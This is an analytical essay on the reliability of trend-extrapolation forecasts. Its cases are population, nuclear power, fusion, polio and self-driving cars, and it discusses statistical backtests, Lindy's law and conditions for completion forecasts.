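In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The estimates rose faster than an exponential curve because the doubling time had been getting shorter.

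Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it fills its surroundings, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster's group thought people might be an exception. They communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at feeding and protecting itself. The group therefore let the growth rate increase with the number of people, N:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

The data gave a k of 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to N. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. Waits of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With the fitted values, the population in year t is

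N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the end date.

The curve fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent. In a rough backtest, the group calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own prediction a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) quotes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

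| Middle of | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. The systems scholar Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-ups in Science, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that the population first fell below the formula around 1993, halfway between the forecast and its end date.

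The trend had ended much earlier. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. By 1993 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, but its totals still matched the real population because the population had started out above the formula's figures.

Since 1975 the world has added a billion people about every 12 years, according to Our World in Data (2022), so growth has been roughly linear. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a growth rate of 0.83 per cent for 2026. At that rate the population would take more than 80 years to double. Shendruk calculates that, under the formula, it would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts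 the current population at 8.2 billion and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to the paper, which was a warning about what would happen if past growth continued. It proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly because of parents' own decisions.

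A reader in 1960 could also have worked out that the population could not follow the curve indefinitely. By late 2022 the curve required growth of 24 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so nearly all of them would have had to give birth every year. Any faster-than-exponential forecast, including those for AI, eventually reaches a limit of this kind, though the limit gives only the latest possible date for the forecast to fail.

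### Nuclear power in 2000

The world's nuclear capacity grew from 0.007 gigawatts (GW) in 1955 to 7 GW in 1965 and about 92 GW in 1975, doubling roughly every year in the first decade and every 2.7 years in the second. These figures come from *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article forecast that capacity in 2000 would most likely be 3,600 GW, and at most 5,300 GW. The US Atomic Energy Commission had recently forecast between 2,450 and 3,950 GW.

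| Year | 1975 forecast, GW | Actual, GW | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | about 135 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 | about 245 | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | about 320 | 4.2 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | about 350 | 10 |

The gap was similar in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where the data were best. The forecast for its members was 2,600 GW. IEA (2001) put their actual capacity at 300 GW, even though several countries had joined since the forecast.

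This official forecast was wrong, but it did not assume that past doublings would continue at the same rate. Extending the growth of 1970–75 to 2000 would have given nearly 190,000 GW. Goodman and Krymm expected growth to slow a lot, with a doubling time of almost five years, and built their total from national plans and market surveys. They started from costs. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74, fuel for a nuclear plant cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. They thought that, on cost alone, nearly every new plant meant to run around the clock should be nuclear from 1980. They then lowered the figure to allow for financing, licensing and public opposition.

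They did not lower it enough, and they were also wrong about electricity demand. They expected 3,600 GW to be nearly 40 per cent of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,500 GW, so their forecast would have been slightly too high even if every power station in the world had been nuclear. They overestimated total capacity by a factor of about 2.6 and nuclear's share, which was about 10 per cent, by a factor of four.

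French planners made the same mistake about demand. They assumed that electricity use would double every ten years, as it had before. Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power, reports that a 1973 study behind the national reactor programme overestimated demand in 2000 by 75 per cent. At the end of the 1970s, when electricity use had clearly stopped doubling every ten years, the planners were still projecting 158 GW of French nuclear capacity for 2000. France had about 63 GW that year, even though its programme was the most successful large one in the world. In the United States, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that a set of models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated energy use in 2000. The one forecast that came close was meant to show what a future powered by renewables might look like.

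The energy price shock that was supposed to help nuclear power also made people use less energy, which removed much of the need for new plants. High interest rates raised the cost of reactors more than that of other power stations, because most of the money for a reactor is spent before it produces any electricity. Construction took longer than planned, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 increased opposition and regulation. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

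Goodman and Krymm's own article gave reason for caution. It listed successive forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. These rose from 40 GW in the 1962 forecast to 151 GW in the 1971 forecast, then fell to 102 GW by 1974, even though fossil fuels were becoming more expensive. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW. The 1974 forecast was about double that, although utilities had already ordered most of the plants that could be ready by 1980.

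By 1980 the IAEA had cut its forecast for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, still at least three times too high. Goodman and Krymm had forecast 663 GW of world nuclear capacity for 1985. In one of the IEA's main scenarios, the world now reaches that capacity in 2040, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*.

### The fusion triple product

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The fuel has to be dense and extremely hot, and it has to hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply the three quantities into one number:

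triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

The confinement time measures how quickly heat leaks out of the fuel. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the published results of fusion experiments since the 1950s, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) adds newer ones. The table covers the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the fuel in place with magnets and has received most of the research money.

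| Year | Tokamak | Triple product, in units of 10²⁰ keV s/m³ | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.0002 | – |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 0.24 | 0.9 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 | about 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 | about 9 years |
| 2023 | JET, Europe | 1.4 | no new record |
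| 2039 (planned) | ITER, international | 74 | – |

The record triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. In 1980, the US Congress passed a law that set the goal of operating a demonstration fusion plant around the turn of the century. Like the nuclear forecasts, this was an official target that nobody had calculated from the doubling time, but the trend made it look reasonable. ITER's planned triple product is 3.2 doublings above the 1995 record, and at the average pace from 1969 to 1995, a machine would have reached it by about 2001.

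No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record in Wurzel and Hsu's table. ITER's *Fusion Energy* gives the record to JT-60, a Japanese machine, probably because laboratories have calculated confinement time differently, but that result is also from the 1990s. JET ran new campaigns with its most powerful fuel in 2021 and 2023 and set records for the total energy released. Those campaigns were meant to test longer pulses and prepare for ITER, so their not beating the 1995 record is weak evidence that the physics had reached a limit.

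The better explanation is that the next step was too big for any single country to take, whereas one laboratory had been able to achieve earlier doublings in a few years. Heat escapes more slowly from a larger body of fuel, so much of the earlier progress had come from building larger machines. ITER's chamber is about ten times the volume of JET's. The Soviet and American leaders endorsed the idea of a joint machine in 1985, but the partners did not sign the construction agreement until 2006, and they now plan to begin running it on full-power fuel in 2039. Meanwhile, American spending on fusion fell after the mid-1980s, although the 1980 law had called for it to rise.

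The private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to avoid that problem with stronger magnets, which would allow a much smaller machine. Wurzel and Hsu list its tokamak, SPARC, for 2027.

The triple product also turned out to be an imperfect proxy for energy. The first thing that matters is the gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. TFTR holds the tokamak record for triple product because its fuel was exceptionally hot, but JET achieved a higher gain in 1997 with a lower triple product. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes its fuel with a magnetic field, has exceeded TFTR's triple product, but at a temperature far too low for a useful gain. Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra heat cannot make up for low density or poor confinement the way density and confinement can make up for each other.

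The most impressive recent results came from another method, laser fusion. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a target containing a small capsule of fuel. The energy gain, which is the energy released by the target divided by the laser energy put into it, was 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. The triple product has fallen in the best shots because the fuel burns so well that it blows itself apart sooner, but gain is the more relevant measure, and it is still rising. However, practical laser fusion probably needs a gain of about 100, and this measure leaves out the electricity that the lasers waste. A power plant would also have to be economical and acceptable to the public, which Wurzel and Hsu consider equally important.

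### Polio after 99 per cent

Polio is a viral disease that can paralyse children for life. In 1988 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, resolved to eradicate it by 2000. Smallpox had been gone for a decade, cheap polio vaccines were available, and countries in the Americas were close to eliminating polio. Member governments chose the 2000 deadline before they had any trend to extrapolate.

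Early in the eradication campaign, the estimated number of cases fell by 99 per cent, from 350,000 in 1988 to fewer than 3,500 in 2000. But eradication means zero cases, and the number rose and fell for the next quarter of a century, even though the campaign had looked nearly finished in 2000.

| Year | Reported cases caused by the wild virus |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 483 |
| 2006 | 1,997 |
| 2012 | 223 |
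| 2017 | 22 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | about 40 |

All of the 2025 cases were in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Counting in halvings gives a better idea of how much was left in 2000. Getting from 350,000 cases to one takes about 18.4 halvings, and the 99 per cent reduction by 2000 accounted for only 6.6 of them, a little over a third. Cases had halved every 1.8 years on average. At that rate the last case would have come in about 2021, and there were six cases that year.

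Forecasts based on halvings can also be too pessimistic, because an outbreak dies out once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. India went from 741 wild polio cases in 2009 to 42 in 2010 and one in 2011, and has had none since. Pakistan and Afghanistan have come close to eliminating wild polio several times but have not yet done so.

Polio is much harder to track than smallpox was. Smallpox gave nearly everyone it infected a recognisable rash, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects, and it can spread through hundreds of children before a doctor sees a case. Stopping it requires immunity in roughly 80 per cent of children or more, and it can keep spreading in a district far below that level even when the national average is high. In parts of northern India, where sanitation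 was poor and other gut infections were common, children needed many more doses than usual to become immune.

The remaining districts were also the hardest for vaccinators to work in. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination after rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from there to about twenty countries that had been free of it. The CIA used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, which increased suspicion, and militants have killed many polio workers since. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan.

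The oral vaccine, which removed the first 99 per cent of cases, now causes many of the remaining ones. It contains a weakened live virus that, in places where few children are immune, can circulate for months and regain its ability to paralyse. Such strains caused more than 1,000 cases in 2020, several times as many as the wild virus.

The programme has still eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus and confined the third to two countries. But donors have spent more than $20 billion on eradication, most of it after the original deadline.

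### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert. The vehicle that went farthest travelled a little over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a simulated city course with other traffic. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and its cars soon drove hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads with a person ready to take over.

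California's official records of how often the safety driver had to intervene show continued improvement. For Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, the distance between interventions grew from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to 13,200 in 2019, doubling roughly every 14 months.

Companies confidently promised self-driving cars within a few years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough to drive in about four and a half years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day soon after 2020. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. These were business plans, partly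 addressed to investors, and none of the companies published a calculation deriving its date from past progress.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Tesla began selling a few robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

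Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 per cent is two nines, and 99.9 per cent is three. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each further nine takes about the same work. His team gained perhaps two or three in his five years at Tesla. He also recalled a nearly faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, which had made him think the technology was close.

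Here is what the nines would mean for the million trips a day that Waymo planned, if the service needed six of them.

| Trips without a failure | Failures per day | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | one-sixth |
| 99% | 10,000 | one-third |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | half |
| 99.99% | 100 | two-thirds |
| 99.999% | 10 | five-sixths |
| 99.9999% | 1 | all |

A passenger on a demonstration ride can't tell these rows apart. Even at 90 per cent, nine rides in ten go perfectly.

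The march of nines occurs near the top of a logistic curve, where the odds of success keep doubling. Each nine after the first few multiplies the odds by ten, which takes 3.3 doublings. If a system succeeds on one per cent of trips today, the exponential formula predicts completion after 6.6 doubling times, but on the logistic curve the system would need 26.6 to reach six nines (99.9999 per cent). An engineer who made Kurzweil's forecast for such a system would underestimate the time by a factor of four, even if the odds kept doubling at the same rate.

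Karpathy's rule comes from experience in one field, and nobody has shown that every nine takes the same amount of work. But it has a plausible explanation: engineers reach each nine by fixing the most common remaining failures, and the failures left are rarer, so engineers have to drive further or simulate more to find them. In December 2025, for example, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle junctions without working lights, but so many of them asked remote staff for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked the streets.

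Waymo is also the best evidence that a technology can still arrive after its forecast date. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, up from about 10,000 in the spring of 2023. That was about 6 per cent of the million daily trips planned for the early 2020s, and well under a hundredth of one per cent of American driving. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and the company calculates that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Remote staff still help in situations the software cannot confidently handle.

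### Signs that forecasters could have seen

Population, nuclear power and fusion stopped growing exponentially because the next doubling depended on something that earlier ones had not needed, such as parents who wanted large families in a richer world, or governments willing to share the cost of one very large machine. With polio and self-driving cars, by contrast, people dealt with the easy cases first and learned little from them about the cases that remained. The last 8 per cent of the genome was also a hard remainder of this kind.

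Where growth later stalled, the first warning was usually a fall in the growth rate. The fusion record's doubling time had tripled by 1984, eleven years before the last record. The growth rate of the world's population peaked about 25 years before the total fell behind von Foerster's formula. Forecasters had been lowering their projections of American nuclear capacity for three years when Goodman and Krymm published theirs.

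However, a longer doubling time is not enough to predict a halt. Moore doubled his predicted doubling time in 1975, and transistor counts have roughly kept to the new pace for fifty years. One difference is that sales of each generation of chips, to thousands of customers, funded development of the next. Fusion experiments had nothing to sell and depended on a few governments, which could stop the trend by postponing one project. A forecaster in the 1980s could have found that nobody had yet agreed to pay for the next three doublings.

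Where the last part was hardest, the percentage completed was misleading. Plotting what remained on a logarithmic scale would have shown how far there was to go, provided that someone had decided how few failures were acceptable. Forecasters can also check whether the remaining cases are harder than the finished ones. By 2000, much of the remaining polio was in places with wars or very weak health services, which vaccinators already knew would be harder than Brazil or China.

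Forecasters could have compared self-driving cars with the safety record of human drivers from the start. American drivers travel nearly 90 million miles for each death on the road and roughly half a million for each crash that the police record. In 2019 Waymo's test drivers took over from the software once every 13,200 miles. If that distance had kept doubling every 14 months, it would have matched the crash figure in about 2025 and the death figure in about 2034. Most takeovers did not prevent a crash, so both dates are probably too late, but this calculation would still have given a forecaster little reason to promise self-driving cars by 2020.

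## Statistical tests of trend forecasts across many technologies

Well-known cases can't show how often trend forecasts work, because people retell them for their outcomes, whether the trend held (the genome and the transistor) or didn't (fusion and polio). Several research groups, most of them including the physicist J. Doyne Farmer, have instead collected cost records for dozens of technologies and tested the same simple rules on all of them. The rules forecast costs fairly well over ten or twenty years, with wide margins of error, but the tests provide much less evidence about completion.

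### Moore's law and Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers backtested six formulas by making forecasts from every possible starting year.

In this literature, Moore's law means that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, has the cost fall by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

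cost = B × (units produced so far)^(−w)

B is a constant, and each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Time and production therefore carried nearly the same information. For example, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* estimates that the price of battery packs falls by 28 per cent with each doubling of production, and that production grows by 60 per cent a year. That growth is about two-thirds of a doubling, so the price falls by about 20 per cent a year, and a forecaster can use either law. If production growth slowed to 20 per cent a year, Wright's law would predict a fall of only 8 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which law would then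 be right.

The difference matters for completion forecasts because production slows as a market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then also fall more slowly, just when lower costs would help win over the last customers.

These tests also give Wright's law information that no real forecaster would have, because they use the actual production figures for the years being forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out error margins for the law and tested them on 51 products. They supplied the future production figures, as Nagy and colleagues had, and even so the two laws performed about equally well. The researchers also point out that lower prices may cause higher production, rather than the reverse, since people buy more when prices fall.

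One of the six formulas combined both laws. It fitted past data well, but its extra parameter had let it fit noise in the data, and it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. An S-curve fitted to early data runs the same risk because its ceiling is an extra parameter.

### A steady trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how wrong a Moore's-law forecast is likely to be. In their model, y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, and each year it changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock:

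y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 0.2, the cost typically ends the year about 20 per cent above or below the level expected from the trend. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology keeps improving at its usual rate from its new position instead of returning to the old trend line.

The forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from, takes their average as an estimate of μ, and extends it τ years ahead. Two things can then go wrong. New shocks will arrive, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ will also be slightly off. Its variance is σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which adds σ²τ²/m. The total is

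variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term becomes the larger one when τ exceeds m, which is when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

Farmer and Lafond backtested their forecasts on the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. They made about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly cost changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks are correlated, so a good year for cost reduction tends to follow another good year. With the same correlation setting for every technology, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons.

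They chose that setting, 0.63, to fit the errors. Averaging over the individual series gave only about 0.25, so the correlation may reflect something else, such as trends that change speed. Progress at the longest horizons also tended to be a little slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

### The margin on a forecast from one per cent

The same model can describe a quantity that grows. Suppose that a project is one per cent complete after seven years of doubling every year, with a σ of 0.2. It has 6.64 doublings left, so m is 7 and τ is 6.64:

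6.64 + 6.64²/7 = 12.9

0.2 × √12.9 = 0.72

One doubling is 0.69 on this scale, so the spread is about one doubling, or one year either way. This is one standard deviation, so about a third of such forecasts would miss by more. Correlated shocks widen the margin to 1.4 years.

An error of about a year in either direction would be excellent for a forecast based on seven years of data, but that range assumes a σ of 0.2, which is optimistically low. Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies were also the most erratic.

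| Technology | Time for cost to halve | σ |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.8 years | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| Memory chips | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 1.9 years | 0.29 |
| Solar panels | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Milk | about 35 years | 0.02 |

The fits to all 53 technologies imply a σ of between 0.4 and 0.55 for a technology that improves twofold every year. With correlated shocks, the margin on the 6.6-year forecast is then roughly three or four years either way. This margin is itself uncertain, because only the first five technologies in the table halved in cost in less than two years, and the other 48 in the sample took more than five years.

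Dates are harder to forecast when a trend is slow, even if it is steady, because each percentage point of error takes longer to make up. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If solar's price fell by about 10 per cent a year, it would match the rival's after 11 years. Their formula gives a margin of error of nearly eight years for that date.

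These margins assume that the trend continues until it reaches the target. The model has no ceiling, so it can't account for growth in a share slowing as the share approaches 100 per cent. A forecaster could apply the model to the odds instead of the share, since the odds keep doubling when the share follows a logistic curve, but the backtests don't show how well that would work.

### Falling costs and growing shares

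Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar costs starts from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and falls by about 10 per cent a year, reaching about 27 cents in 2024. The actual price that year was about 26 cents. The forecast's margin of error was a factor of two either way, so a result this close was partly luck.

In an appendix, they also extrapolated solar's share of the world's energy. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for thirty years and supplied about 0.22 per cent of the total. If that growth continued, it would supply 20 per cent in 2027, which implies roughly 10 per cent by 2025. The actual share was about 4 per cent, by the counting method usual when they wrote. They presented the forecast as a simple extrapolation without error margins and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They noted that a forecast of nuclear power based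 on production up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, avoided the problem by not forecasting shares. They applied Wright's law, with error margins, to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. They set the amounts installed by hand in three scenarios, and in the fastest one the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050. They calculated an 80 per cent chance that this scenario would cost less than keeping the present energy system. The model therefore estimates what completion would cost, but not how likely it is to happen.

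### What the samples leave out

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that lasted. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures. This rule was sensible, but it excluded any product that failed in less than ten years.

Farmer and Lafond's sample is narrower still. They removed 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to remove using the whole record, which a forecaster at its start would not have had. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The backtests' success therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving.

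The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. Many of those series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil price quadrupled, and oil is the raw material for many of the products. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample and got nearly the same pattern of errors, so no single technology accounts for the result. This check doesn't test for survivorship bias, though, because every half came from the same set of surviving technologies.

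Lists of promising technologies drawn up in advance avoid this bias, because nobody yet knows which ones will last. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) judged the breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine Technology Review to be poor forecasts. It recommends watching components that are already improving rapidly, such as computer chips. This method also follows trends, so it works only once a trend exists.

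### Trends compared with experts

Even a crude trend can be worth using if the alternatives are worse, and for solar costs they were much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from the large energy models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of a solar installation between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 per cent a year, and the largest was less than 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, to about a fifth of its starting level. Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar, and solar costs repeatedly fell below it. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but governments had little else to plan with.

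Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts and models more directly. They collected the ranges of likely future costs that energy specialists had given other researchers over the previous decade, and produced similar ranges from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They then checked both sets against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were usually too narrow. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

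Both groups underestimated progress in five of the six cases. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the institutes involved, the researchers caution that results for six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models are better in general. The same policies and market affected all six, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to six.

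Experts also underestimated how quickly battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 forecasts that pointed to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

Experts do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each customer. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

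Professional futurists have a weaker record than either group, though scoring them is difficult. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credits Kurzweil with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent. A stricter reading of a published list of Kurzweil's predictions gives 7 per cent. Most of these predictions concern products and how people will use them, so the gap between the scores depends on how generously the grader reads the wording. A cost forecast in dollars per watt leaves much less room for interpretation.

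### Does a trend's age show how long it will last?

None of these models can show when a trend will break. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) responds to people who answer every AI forecast by saying that all exponentials eventually level off. He agrees that they do, but argues that this isn't a forecast unless it includes a date. His examples of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early include the official solar outlooks, a sigmoid that a Wharton team fit to AI data, and years of United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

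For anyone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we have no cause to think we are seeing the trend at a special moment in its life. If every moment is equally likely, a trend that is a years old will last at least another x years with probability

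a / (a + x)

This is one half when x equals a. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula gives an even chance of another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite.)

A project that has doubled every year for seven years and reached one per cent needs the trend to last another 6.64 years to finish. Under the rule, the probability of that is 7/13.64, or 51 per cent. A forecaster who knows only the trend's age should therefore give Kurzweil's seven-year forecast roughly even odds, before allowing for any slowdown near the total.

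Alexander concedes the obvious objection to Lindy's law, that the cause of growth is better evidence of how long it will last than its age is. Two of the failed trends support this objection. In 1960, the growth of the world's population had been speeding up for nearly two thousand years, so Lindy's law implied about a 0.5% chance of a change within ten years. The growth rate peaked within the decade. In 1995, fusion's triple product had been setting records for 26 years, so Lindy's law implied an even chance of another 26. The records stopped immediately because further progress needed a bigger machine, which the partners had not yet agreed to build.

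However, knowing some of the causes can also make a forecast worse. Engineers who predicted the end of Moore's law usually knew why the current method would fail, but not what would replace it. The energy modellers had far more information about solar power than a two-parameter formula uses, yet their forecasts were worse. The backtests don't show whether knowing the causes helps. Adding production, a rough measure of the effort behind a technology, improved only slightly on forecasts based on time alone, but this was because production and time had increased together.

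Forecasts based on causes seem to be better than forecasts based on a trend's age when the causes yield a number or a date. In one of Alexander's examples, an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet. A forecaster who can say only that "something will get in the way" has no good reason to depart from the even odds based on the trend's age.

Lindy's law also has problems. One is that a trend's age can be unclear. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching things into space began to fall faster, relative to the amount launched, around 2010. The trend is about 16 years old if counted from that change, which gives a 38 per cent chance that it changes within the next ten years. If counted from the beginning, it is nearly 70 years old and the chance is 13 per cent. Another problem is that people tend to notice a trend after it has produced something spectacular,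 rather than at a random moment, and nobody knows whether that usually happens early or late in its life.

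## Conditions under which the argument works

If a forecaster knows only how long a trend has lasted, the odds are roughly even that it will last as long again. The earlier cases suggest five conditions the forecaster can check to improve on that guess.

1. The total is fixed and known. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so one per cent of it was a definite amount. Nobody can say what one per cent of all technological progress is.
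2. What people count is what they want. A chess rating measures the ability to win at chess, which was the goal. Computing power was only part of what human-level AI needed.
3. The remaining part is no harder than the part already done. The last one per cent of polio cases were in the places where vaccinators find it hardest to work.
4. The cause of the doublings is known and can last through those that remain. Sales of each generation of chips paid for the next, while the next big fusion machine had to wait for several governments to agree to share the cost.
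5. Few doublings remain compared with those already seen. Kurzweil's chess forecast extended twenty years of ratings by less than ten. In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, a forecast that looks as far ahead as the record looks back has twice the variance that future shocks alone would cause. If it looks twice as far ahead, it has three times that variance.

The table rates each case on what was true when the forecast was made, whether or not the forecaster knew it.

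| Forecast | Known total | Right measure | Rest no harder | Lasting cause | Few doublings left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, the part with most genes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | Finished in 2003, on time |
| Genome, every letter | yes | yes | no | no | partly | Finished in 2023 |
| Solar, all energy by 2028 | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | Under 2% in 2025 |
| Transistors per chip | no | partly | no | yes | – | Still doubling, no finish |
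| Chess champion by 1998 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1997 |
| Human-level AI, from hardware | no | no | unclear | yes | partly | Hardware came long before software |
| Infinite population by 2026 | no | – | no | no | no | 8.3 billion |
| Nuclear power, 3,600 GW by 2000 | partly | yes | unclear | no | yes | About 350 GW |
| Fusion plant by about 2000 | yes | partly | no | no | yes | No tokamak record since the 1990s |
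| Polio gone, as seen from 2000 | yes | yes | no | partly | no | About 40 wild cases in 2025 |
| Self-driving cars by about 2020 | no | partly | no | yes | no | Years late, in a few cities |

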